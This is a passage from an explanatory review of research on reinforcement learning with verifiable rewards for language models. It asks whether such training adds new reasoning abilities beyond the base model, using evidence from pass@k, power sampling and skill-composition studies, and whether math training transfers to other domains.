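Power sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO training had not included. It also kept the base model's high pass@k at large k. But lowering the sampling temperature alone accounted for 19 of the 25 points power sampling gained on MATH500, so the measured benefit of any method depends heavily on how researchers sample the base model for comparison.

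Later versions of the method need less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes one that runs 7 to 40 times faster and does at least as well in 13 of 16 comparisons. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes another that rewrites mainly at the few points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain.

### What later tests found

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems and got much weaker results. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, GRPO raised the pass@1 of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 10.0% to 19.3%, while power sampling gave no consistent gain over simpler ways of sampling the base model. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training across three pairs of models. Making the base model's most likely answers even more likely therefore can't account for most of what RLVR does.

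In a further experiment, the base model wrote each solution, but wherever its most likely next token differed from the trained model's, the program used the trained model's choice. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet accuracy rose to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered accuracy, to 4.5% in one test, so the placement of such words matters as well as their number.

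The base model could evidently carry out most of each solution once it was steered at the right moments. That fits the view that RLVR makes existing abilities more reliable, but it also shows that the base model can lack a separate skill, such as noticing when to check for double counting. Zhang and colleagues point out that the experiment can't show whether the base model would ever have made the same choices unaided.

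Their pass@k curves repeat the earlier pattern, except that the base model does not clearly win. At k = 256, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points across five models. These results support the finding that ordinary RLVR adds little at large k, but they give less reason to think it usually causes a large loss there.

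The finding may not extend to the largest training runs. Yue and colleagues tested it only on models with at most 32 billion parameters, and their own training lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Some experiments have raised pass@k at large k by training for longer, by training on basic skills that combine into harder ones, or by using curricula with some help from a stronger model.

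### Tasks without an answer key

Pass@k depends on an automatic check because every sample has to be graded. To compute pass@256 for essays, people would have to judge 256 essays for each prompt. A model could grade them instead, but its mistakes would add up across samples, just as lucky guesses do. If it wrongly passed 1% of bad essays, it would pass at least one in a batch of 256 bad essays about 92% of the time. The pass@k studies therefore give no direct evidence about hard-to-check tasks.

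Power sampling needs no verifier, and Karan and Du also tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. With ordinary sampling, Qwen2.5-7B won 7.1% of the comparisons. It won 7.6% after GRPO training on mathematics and 8.6% with power sampling. The differences are small, and a model judged the replies. The base model's most likely reply may also be its most conventional, which would suit a routine email better than an essay.

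## Evidence that training can add abilities

The finding that base models catch up with their trained versions comes from particular training runs and does not establish a general limit on reinforcement learning. Many of these runs were short and used problems that the base model could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues, who reported the best-known results, left open whether models trained on a larger scale could overtake the base model. Yuan, Chen and colleagues point out in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that earlier systems with no pretraining learned new skills through reinforcement learning. They suspect that language models learn little in these tests because the models already have the skills that the training problems reward.

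### Longer training

A small study, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), contains evidence both for and against the idea that training adds abilities. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 school word problems for which its most likely answer had previously been wrong. But the untrained model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Continuing a training run for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grader ignored formatting.

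In 2025, researchers at Nvidia introduced ProRL, a method for sustaining reinforcement learning over thousands of steps, and concluded that it expands what a model can solve. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate R1's solutions. Their version of GRPO filters out unanimous groups, as DAPO does, and lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster than usual. It also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, but periodically updates that copy so that learning can continue.

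Four of ProRL's developers later helped to test it with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Invisible Leash?* that ProRL raised one-attempt accuracy on hard graph-coloring puzzles from 12% to 96%, though the starting model reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model up to the largest number of attempts. Across 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved.

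Lucky guesses may exaggerate those losses. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while the first ProRL model solved 83.3%. With that many attempts, random guessing would find the right answer to an AIME problem 99.97% of the time.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes a similar turnover. After ordinary RLVR, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed an even larger number that the base model had solved, so the total fell. Some of this must be chance, since a model can fail a problem 256 times and then solve it on a retest without any training. Stronger evidence is that updating the model only on the problems that were hardest for it raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

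ProRL's progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, then continued from the stalled model with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and its scores rose again. Their explanation concerns correct tokens that none of the attempts happen to use. An update can accidentally make such a token less likely. In their simplified model of a single update, a token with probability p contributes to this side effect, on average, in proportion to:

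p²(1 − p)^N

Here N is the number of attempts, and (1 − p)^N is the chance that none of them uses the token. For a token with a 1% probability, that chance is 85% with 16 attempts and 0.6% with 512. Yue and colleagues tried a smaller increase, from 8 attempts to 32, which helped slightly but left the base model ahead at large k. The rise in BroRL's scores doesn't show whether its model outperformed the original model at large k.

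*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it. But on the AIME 2025 and Minerva benchmarks, Wu and colleagues saw the range widen partway through training and end narrower than it began. Extra training steps can widen the range, but evidently they don't always do so.

### When reliable steps add up

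A long solution can be out of a model's reach even if each of its steps is fairly easy. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the answer. If the mistakes are independent:

P(whole solution) = pⁿ

For a problem with 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
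|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004% | about 1% |
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 18% |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 12% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 36% | almost 100% |

If each step has a 0.60 probability of success, the model would need about 19,000 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem once, so the problem would nearly always appear unsolvable in a pass@256 test. At 0.95 per step, the model would succeed on more than a third of attempts. Training that only made the steps more reliable would have produced a solution the base model almost never reached.

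In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang and colleagues tested this idea with invented algebra problems, some presented as knitting instructions or Rubik's cube moves. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO for 100 steps on problems with a single operation, then tested them on problems with two to five. Of the test problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, it solved 22.6% at least one time in eight after training. The average success rate on those problems was 60%, far too high to be due to luck.

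Accuracy fell with each added operation roughly as the formula predicts. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps also correlated with its accuracy on the whole problem (0.69 to 0.96 across most of the models). However, the models earned almost no reward at the start, even on single operations, so some of the improvement may have come from learning the notation or the answer format.

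Training also made Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, while Qwen models mostly retained these skills. GRPO raises the average reward, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh the loss of a rarer skill.

### Learning to combine functions

Yuan and colleagues found a case in which practice on single steps was not enough, so reliable steps can't be all that matters. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does by fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions. In the next stage, the model was given only the names and had to work out the result of expressions such as func_16(func_15(x)). The tests used functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

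| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two functions | 64% | 27% |

The model in the first row got about 90% of single-function problems right. If mistakes on individual functions had been its only problem, it should have solved about 0.9³, or 73%, of the problems with three functions. But in more than half of its failures it ignored the nesting, for instance by working out only one of the functions. After reinforcement learning on problems with two functions, the model never made that mistake, and most of its remaining errors were mistakes in working out a single function. Training had taught it to work through a nested expression in order, a skill it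 needed however accurate it was on single functions.

On the harder problems, those with five functions, the trained model's pass@k lead over the base model grew from 4 percentage points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in earlier studies. A new skill could therefore go unnoticed on a benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems, because the base model already solves many of them.

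The skill carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on strings that included two-function problems raised this to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it only to about 20%. A model without the Countdown basics failed completely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown itself and found that the models could handle more numbers than they had practised with, and solutions with unfamiliar structures.

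In other experiments, reinforcement learning couldn't teach models to combine skills from scratch. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had models write short programs that transform colored grids. Models that had learned only single operations still scored 0% on two-operation problems after GRPO. Fine-tuning on 250 two-operation examples that couldn't be solved with a single operation raised pass@64 to 33.6%. In their main comparison, GRPO after such fine-tuning added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and none at 256 or more, and it didn't help with longer programs. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning helped a model progress from two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had seen two-part examples during fine-tuning.

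The difference may depend on whether the model ever succeeds before training. GRPO needs some correct answers to reinforce, and Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems if it had enough attempts. The type of task might matter too, since these studies differ in much more than their starting success rates.

Even when training succeeds, it has so far helped models combine skills in new ways more readily than come up with new ideas. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes models that learned to write programs simulating moving objects. Their success rate rose from near zero to 60–70% on combinations of skills they had not practised together, but stayed near zero when the objects moved in a fundamentally new way. *OMEGA* (2025) found weaker results in mathematics. Models often scored above 69% on the separate skills they had practised but didn't reliably combine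 them, and they rarely found new strategies.

### Problems on which every attempt fails

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, it can first be shown successful solutions. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) compares reinforcement learning on chains of four string functions with and without this help. Without it, accuracy stayed below 3%. Fine-tuning on worked examples of combined functions brought accuracy to 40% in one setting and 48% in another. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50% and 61%, using half as many training tokens as the unaided runs.

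Cai and colleagues applied the same principle to competition mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Each round of their method has three stages:

1. The model attempts each training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems by how soon it finds a correct answer.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to ten problems that the first model solves only rarely and ten just beyond its reach. The first model learns from these 20 examples by fine-tuning.
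3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems chosen to include many that it can now sometimes solve.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the five starting models, whereas ordinary RLVR had left it almost unchanged. Before training, the models had failed 538 test problems in all 256 attempts. Afterwards they solved 226 of those and failed 38 that they had solved before. Chance could explain some of the 226, but not the fall in unsolved problems from 538 to 350.

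The starting scores are surprisingly low, however. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems in one attempt and 23.3% within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base, which has only been pretrained, scored 20% on the same contest in one attempt. Cai and colleagues' test settings may have lowered their models' scores, perhaps by cutting off long answers, and some of the gain might come from learning to cope with those settings. The comparison with ordinary RLVR also can't separate the effect of the stronger model's solutions from that of choosing problems by difficulty.

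### How much of the dispute is about words

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any correct solution. Yuan and colleagues note that any reasonable model would eventually succeed with unlimited attempts. By that standard, training never adds an ability, and the claim that it only sharpens existing ones is uninformative because it is true of every model.

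Researchers avoid this by limiting the number of attempts, but their conclusion then depends on the limit. In the 20-step example, the ability would usually appear new in a test with 256 attempts, but in one with 100,000 it would appear to be an old ability that had become more reliable. Wang and colleagues call the result a new capability, even though they attribute it to sharper steps. Someone else could call the same result sharpening and still agree with them about everything that happened inside the model.

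When a solution goes from succeeding once in 27,000 attempts to once in three, a user who can make only ten attempts benefits greatly, whether or not the change is called a new ability. The choice of label also doesn't settle whether training only strengthens the individual steps or also changes how the model combines them.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether training can add abilities in a setting where they knew all the pretraining data and could check every step. They pretrained a model on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single rewrites. Later it began to combine several rewrites into one valid step and reuse these shortcuts on other problems. In a second experiment, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO could find, within 16 attempts, compact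 simplifications of logic circuits that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. The shortcuts also worked on a kind of circuit that had never required them during training.

These shortcuts are new in a stronger sense than a more reliable chain of old steps would be. They still depended on pretraining, because they appeared only when the model had already learned to combine single rewrites into longer procedures.

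### The choices that training changes

In the experiment described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used the trained model's preferred token wherever it differed from the base model's, about 250 times in an average answer. This recovered most of the gain from training.

To find out whether the base model merely needed to commit to its own best guess, they ran a control in which it used its own first choice at the points of disagreement:

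| How the answer was written | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice at disagreements | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Base model with the trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 40.0% |

After the same opening word, the base model's top-ranked tokens added 1.5 points, while the trained model's added 5.2. Training had therefore changed which token ranked highest at those positions, as well as how probable it was. This is evidence against the idea that RLVR only strengthens the base model's existing tendencies.

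It is much harder to say what the trained model learned. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. Three-quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and only about 2% were opening or pause words such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules lowered accuracy. Under one such rule, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word almost six times per answer.

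The combined model also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, about 6 points more than either model alone. Choosing at random between complete answers from the two models gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from mixing their choices within an answer. The trained model had evidently learned something useful that its own pass@256 didn't show, perhaps because its answers had become less varied. The combined model's lead over the base model could still be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points.

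These results partly support both sides. The base model already had most of the necessary skills, but strengthening its existing tendencies produced few of the choices that mattered.

### A first success to build on

When training added abilities, the model usually had a way to earn rewards early. Yuan and colleagues' model could sometimes solve two-function problems, and Wang and colleagues' models practised single operations before facing longer problems. Cai and colleagues supplied solutions from a stronger model. Long runs with hundreds of attempts per problem are another way to earn rewards, because a rare success has more chances to occur and be reinforced.

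All of these experiments relied on automatic checks, both to reward the models and to measure what they had learned. But Wang and colleagues' models improved at problems with several operations without ever being rewarded for solving one. This suggests that RLVR could help with a hard-to-check task if some of its steps are checkable. A market analysis, for example, involves calculations and data searches that a program can score, and a model that did them more reliably would probably write a better analysis.

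The string experiments suggest that the model might also need practice at putting the steps together, and no program could score the result if the task were a market analysis. The formula for chained steps also doesn't fit such work well, because an analyst can get every figure right and still recommend the wrong investment. In the algebra problems, a model that gets every step right has the right answer.

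## Whether training on mathematics and code improves other abilities

In 2025, two groups tested whether training a model only on mathematics also improves its performance in other fields, such as programming, medicine or law, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. Almost all their tests had answer keys, so the results are only weak evidence about work that can't be checked automatically.

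### Eighteen models and their starting points

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with the versions their developers had started from. The 16 benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and knowledge-heavy subjects such as medicine, law and finance. For each group of benchmarks, they calculated a weighted average gain:

average gain = Σ N·R·(A_after − A_before) / Σ N·R

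N is the number of problems in a benchmark, R is the number of times each model was run on it, and A is the model's accuracy.

On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.19 points in other subjects. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 points on the knowledge-heavy tests. Training on either mathematics or code improved performance on the other, and models trained only on code improved more on mathematics (15.44 points) than on code (9.49).

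Outside their training subjects, individual models' results ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3. Two models from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in their training subject. Without those two, the average change in training subjects is a loss of 0.2 points. Still, 13 of the 18 models gained more or lost less in their training subjects than in others.

Answer format probably explains much of the two outlying results. On MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, the 7-billion-parameter starting model scored 0.5%, while a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 67.3%. The larger model is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming, so the grader probably couldn't read its answers. The 14-billion-parameter starting model scored 4.3% on TabFact, which asks whether statements about a table are true or false, although guessing would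 have given about 50%. It scored 64.7% after training, but the gain may mostly reflect learning to give a readable answer rather than better reasoning about tables.

### One subject at a time

The 18 developers had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own training. They began with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They trained three copies of it, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain, using GRPO with the same settings and a right-or-wrong reward.

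| Benchmark | Before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge-heavy tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9% | 31.9% | 29.6% | 32.3% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 84.2% | 87.1% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.5% | 20.3% | 15.8% | 18.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 47.4% | 51.4% | 54.0% | 49.3% |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6% | 63.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
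| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.1% |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 66.8% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 44.7% | 47.2% | 41.4% |

Training on mathematics raised the mathematics average by 3.13 points and lowered the average on the other tests by 1.81. Programming scores mostly rose, so the losses came from the knowledge-heavy tests, mainly those on finance. PubMedQA and TabFact scores rose slightly, and LegalBench scores barely changed. MedQA scores were close to chance before and after training.

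Training on knowledge-heavy tasks significantly improved mathematics scores, but training on mathematics did not improve scores on the knowledge-heavy tests as a group. This is only weak evidence that mathematical reasoning is of little use in medicine or law, because the model trained on knowledge-heavy tasks also got worse on those tests, even though its reward during training rose by 71%. A model this small may know too little medicine or finance for better reasoning to make a difference.

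Hu and colleagues think transfer depends on how similar the reasoning is. To measure this, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 work through 1,470 tasks and GPT-4o label each step, for example as planning, calculation or checking. They then compared the mix of steps in each pair of domains using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical:

J(p, q) = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-heavy tasks, and 0.69 between code and knowledge-heavy tasks. The low figure for mathematics and code fits the easy transfer between them. However, the measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training on knowledge-heavy tasks helped with mathematics but not the reverse. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-heavy tasks already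 contain the main elements of structured reasoning, but they did not test this.

Changing the algorithm to DAPO made little difference. With longer training on mathematics, the gain on mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, while the decline on other tasks grew from 0.3 points to 1.5.

Changing the starting model mattered more. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it gained 6.47 points on mathematics and 1.41 points elsewhere. Its MedQA score rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, while its MBPP score fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. The model had probably learned many of the MedQA answers before this training, and then learned to finish its reasoning and state a choice clearly. It can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems.

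### A larger model that improved elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found much broader gains. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, which had only been pretrained, on 47,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned two other copies on a stronger model's correct solutions to the same problems, one on solutions with long reasoning and the other on solutions without it.

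| Benchmark | Before | After reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% | 16.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 69.3% |
| HeadQA (health exams) | 37.6% | 40.2% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
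| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 74.0% | 38.2% | 66.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| HaluEval (recognizing false content) | 35.7% | 40.7% | 2.3% | 3.3% |

Huan and colleagues class the last four benchmarks as non-reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on these from 45.7% to 53.2%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 21.1% with long reasoning and 29.0% without. On the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the average from 30.2% to about 51.0%. (The paper prints 60.0%, which doesn't match its own scores.)

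To compare models that had improved at mathematics by different amounts, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. They first calculate the average relative gain in each group of benchmarks, then divide it by the average relative gain in mathematics:

ΔR_group = average of (score after − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100 × ΔR_group / ΔR_mathematics

A positive index means that performance also improved outside mathematics. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other reasoning tasks and 29.3 on non-reasoning tasks. The fine-tuned models scored −41.2 with long reasoning and −250.2 without it on non-reasoning tasks.

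The individual scores are a better guide than the index, which can be very misleading when a starting score is low. Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, has an index of 104.5 for non-reasoning tasks, as if its gains had transferred completely, but its CoQA score rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%, its HaluEval score rose only from 1.1% to 2.1%, and its other two scores fell. A small gain in mathematics can also inflate the index. The copy fine-tuned without long reasoning has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, largely because it improved so little at mathematics.

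Huan and colleagues also looked at why reinforcement learning did less damage than fine-tuning. They measured how far each method had moved the model's token probabilities, using the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing has changed. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after fine-tuning without long reasoning. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, learns from the model's own answers, so it can raise the score with small adjustments, while fine-tuning trains the model to imitate another model's way of writing.

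### How much was answer format

CoQA, which asks questions about a passage given to the model, accounts for about 60% of the rise in the non-reasoning average. The base model answered only 10% of the questions correctly even though it had the passage, so it may have had trouble giving the short answers the grader expected. Without CoQA, the Transferability Index for non-reasoning tasks falls from 29.3 to about 4.6. Instruction following, perhaps the most useful of the non-reasoning skills in everyday work, improved by only 0.8 points.

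The same doubt applies to the planning benchmark. Its questions were multiple-choice, and the base model scored 10.7%, worse than guessing. All three trained copies scored 65% to 69%, so almost any training seems to have fixed the problem. On the other three reasoning benchmarks, reinforcement learning still raised the average score from 36.6% to 46.2%. The gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are the study's best evidence that practice in mathematics improved reasoning elsewhere, though format may have contributed to those gains too.

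Answer format may also exaggerate the harm from fine-tuning. Huan and colleagues tested the finished Qwen3-14B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. It scored 90.5% on IFEval without long reasoning and 42.9% with it, and its HaluEval score fell from 70.7% to 5.5%. Lost knowledge can't explain these drops, because the same model took both tests. The graders may have treated the visible reasoning as part of the reply, which would also lower the scores of the copy that had learned to reason at length.

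Some of the harm was real, however. When Huan and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model for a resignation email, it went over the instructions repetitively for more than 3,000 tokens and never wrote one. The model trained by reinforcement learning wrote a usable email.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, training on mathematics improved programming, and scores on health exams changed by less than 3 points in the main runs. Huan and colleagues draw their sharpest contrast between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues compare each model with its own earlier version. Reinforcement learning can preserve other abilities much better than fine-tuning does and still add little to them.

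The models also differed in their earlier training. A model that has only been pretrained often rambles or answers in the wrong form, and reinforcement learning on any subject can correct this. The small model that Hu and colleagues used had already learned from R1 how to reason at length and state an answer, so it had less to gain.

Model size is another possible explanation, although Hu and colleagues found no consistent tendency for larger models to transfer better. A 14-billion-parameter model contains more scientific knowledge that better reasoning could use. But among the DeepCoder models, which were trained on code, the 1.5-billion-parameter version gained 4.0 points in other subjects and the 14-billion-parameter version lost 5.7.

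Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, showed how much the comparison matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning solutions, saved versions along the way, and then trained the final version on mathematics with DAPO. They tracked six tests outside mathematics:

| Test | Best version during fine-tuning | End of fine-tuning | After mathematics training |
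|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tests | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 61.4 | 52.1 | 52.3 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 67.0 | 59.5 | 65.2 |
| Safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA) | 27.7 | 26.4 | 32.1 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average by 3.5 points from the end of fine-tuning but left it 0.6 points below the best earlier version. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly restores abilities that fine-tuning had damaged. The comparison with the best earlier version is slightly unfair to reinforcement learning, because they chose that version by its results on tests outside mathematics, and luck will have raised its score. The SuperGPQA score also rose well above its earlier level, so restoration doesn't explain the results on every test. A 3-billion-parameter model recovered much less,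 rising from 42.0 to 43.6, still below its earlier best of 46.4.

### Training on several subjects

If gains transfer unreliably, developers can train on more subjects directly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 training examples in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reasoning about tables. Two models trained on it, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, led other openly trained models across 17 benchmarks. The paper argues that reinforcement learning can draw out existing knowledge in mathematics, code and science, which pretraining covers well, but is more likely to build new reasoning skills in less familiar domains. If so, training on mathematics should transfer best to subjects that pretraining also covers well.

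Subjects also differ in how much training on one improves performance on others. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a training schedule that estimates this from the direction of the parameter updates each subject produces, and favors the subjects that should help others most. A schedule based only on how fast a model is improving at each subject can spend too much time on one that barely helps with the others. On two small models, the paper's schedule beat several other schedules by 1.6 to 2.8 points, averaged over 14 benchmarks.

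Training on a mix of subjects can also lower some scores. Hu and colleagues trained a model on 13,333 problems from each of their three domains. Its average rose by 1.9 points on programming tests but fell by 3.6 on mathematics tests and 2.2 on knowledge-heavy tests. The fall in mathematics came largely from MATH-500, where the score dropped from 84.2% to 66.0%. That drop is hard to interpret, because a longer run on mathematics alone also scored only about 73% there while improving on the other three mathematics tests. Something other than mathematical ability was probably affecting the MATH-500 scores.

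According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained each model on several domains together, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialist models and then combined them. *CARE-RL* (2026) describes two main obstacles to training on several domains: the loss of earlier abilities during training on new domains, and unreliable rewards for tasks that no program can check.

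### Abilities that get worse

The clearest loss is in instruction following. Huan and colleagues found positive transfer in every reinforcement-learning model they tested except DAPO-Qwen-32B, a model trained on mathematics. Its IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8%, and it also got worse on the other three non-reasoning benchmarks. The starting score is suspiciously high, because the version of the same model trained to follow instructions scored only 79.1%. But Jin and colleagues also found that mathematics training did not restore instruction following, even as other abilities recovered.

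A reward for correct answers does not depend on whether a reply stays under a word limit or uses the format a user asked for. A program can easily check whether a reply follows IFEval's instructions, so a developer who notices that a model has become worse at following them can add similar instructions to the training data, as Lambert and colleagues did. Benchmarks like IFEval would not show whether a model's advice had become less thoughtful.

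The evidence on factual errors is mixed. HaluEval scores rose by 5 points in Huan and colleagues' controlled run but fell from 52.1% to 25.5% for DAPO-Qwen-32B. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize false content, not whether it avoids false claims in its own writing. On TruthfulQA, the 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues trained recovered most of what it had lost.

Narrow training on any subject can reduce performance on others. Fino1-8B, a model trained on finance, fell from 61.1% to 28.7% on LegalBench and from 32.6% to 12.8% on PubMedQA. These drops could be due to the developers' training recipe as a whole or to the model's answer format.

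### Conversation and writing

A program can score the answers in all six Guru domains, and even in the tests that Huan and colleagues call non-reasoning. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested models on tasks that are harder to check. They trained the models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems with a rule-based verifier, then gave them the open-ended requests in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares each reply with one from a version of GPT-4. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on ordinary chat requests with a reward model.

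| Starting model | Benchmark | Before | After mathematics with a verifier | After chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval | 14.2% | 35.6% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | 45.6% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 20.8% | 23.3% | 35.1% |
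| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 26.0% | 27.2% | 45.9% |

The two Qwen models, which had only been pretrained, improved greatly after training only on mathematics, while the Llama model, which had already been trained to respond to requests, hardly improved. This difference supports the idea that much of the apparent transfer comes from learning to answer properly. Before mathematics training, a quarter of the smaller Qwen model's Arena-Hard replies ran on until they hit the length limit, compared with only 3% afterwards. Most of its gain on AlpacaEval also came in the first third of training. However, the Llama model improved by only 3 points on MATH-500, so it had little mathematical progress to transfer.

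To test whether a wider range of checkable questions would help, Yin and colleagues also trained the smaller Qwen model on science, business, economics and history questions with reference answers. It reached 35.1% on AlpacaEval, about 5 points more than with mathematics alone. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many questions of this kind, reached 30.3%. In these tests, then, a wider range of subjects did little to improve open-ended replies. AI companies are counting on a different sort of variety, with larger models working through long tasks in thousands of environments, so this result is only weak evidence against their approach.

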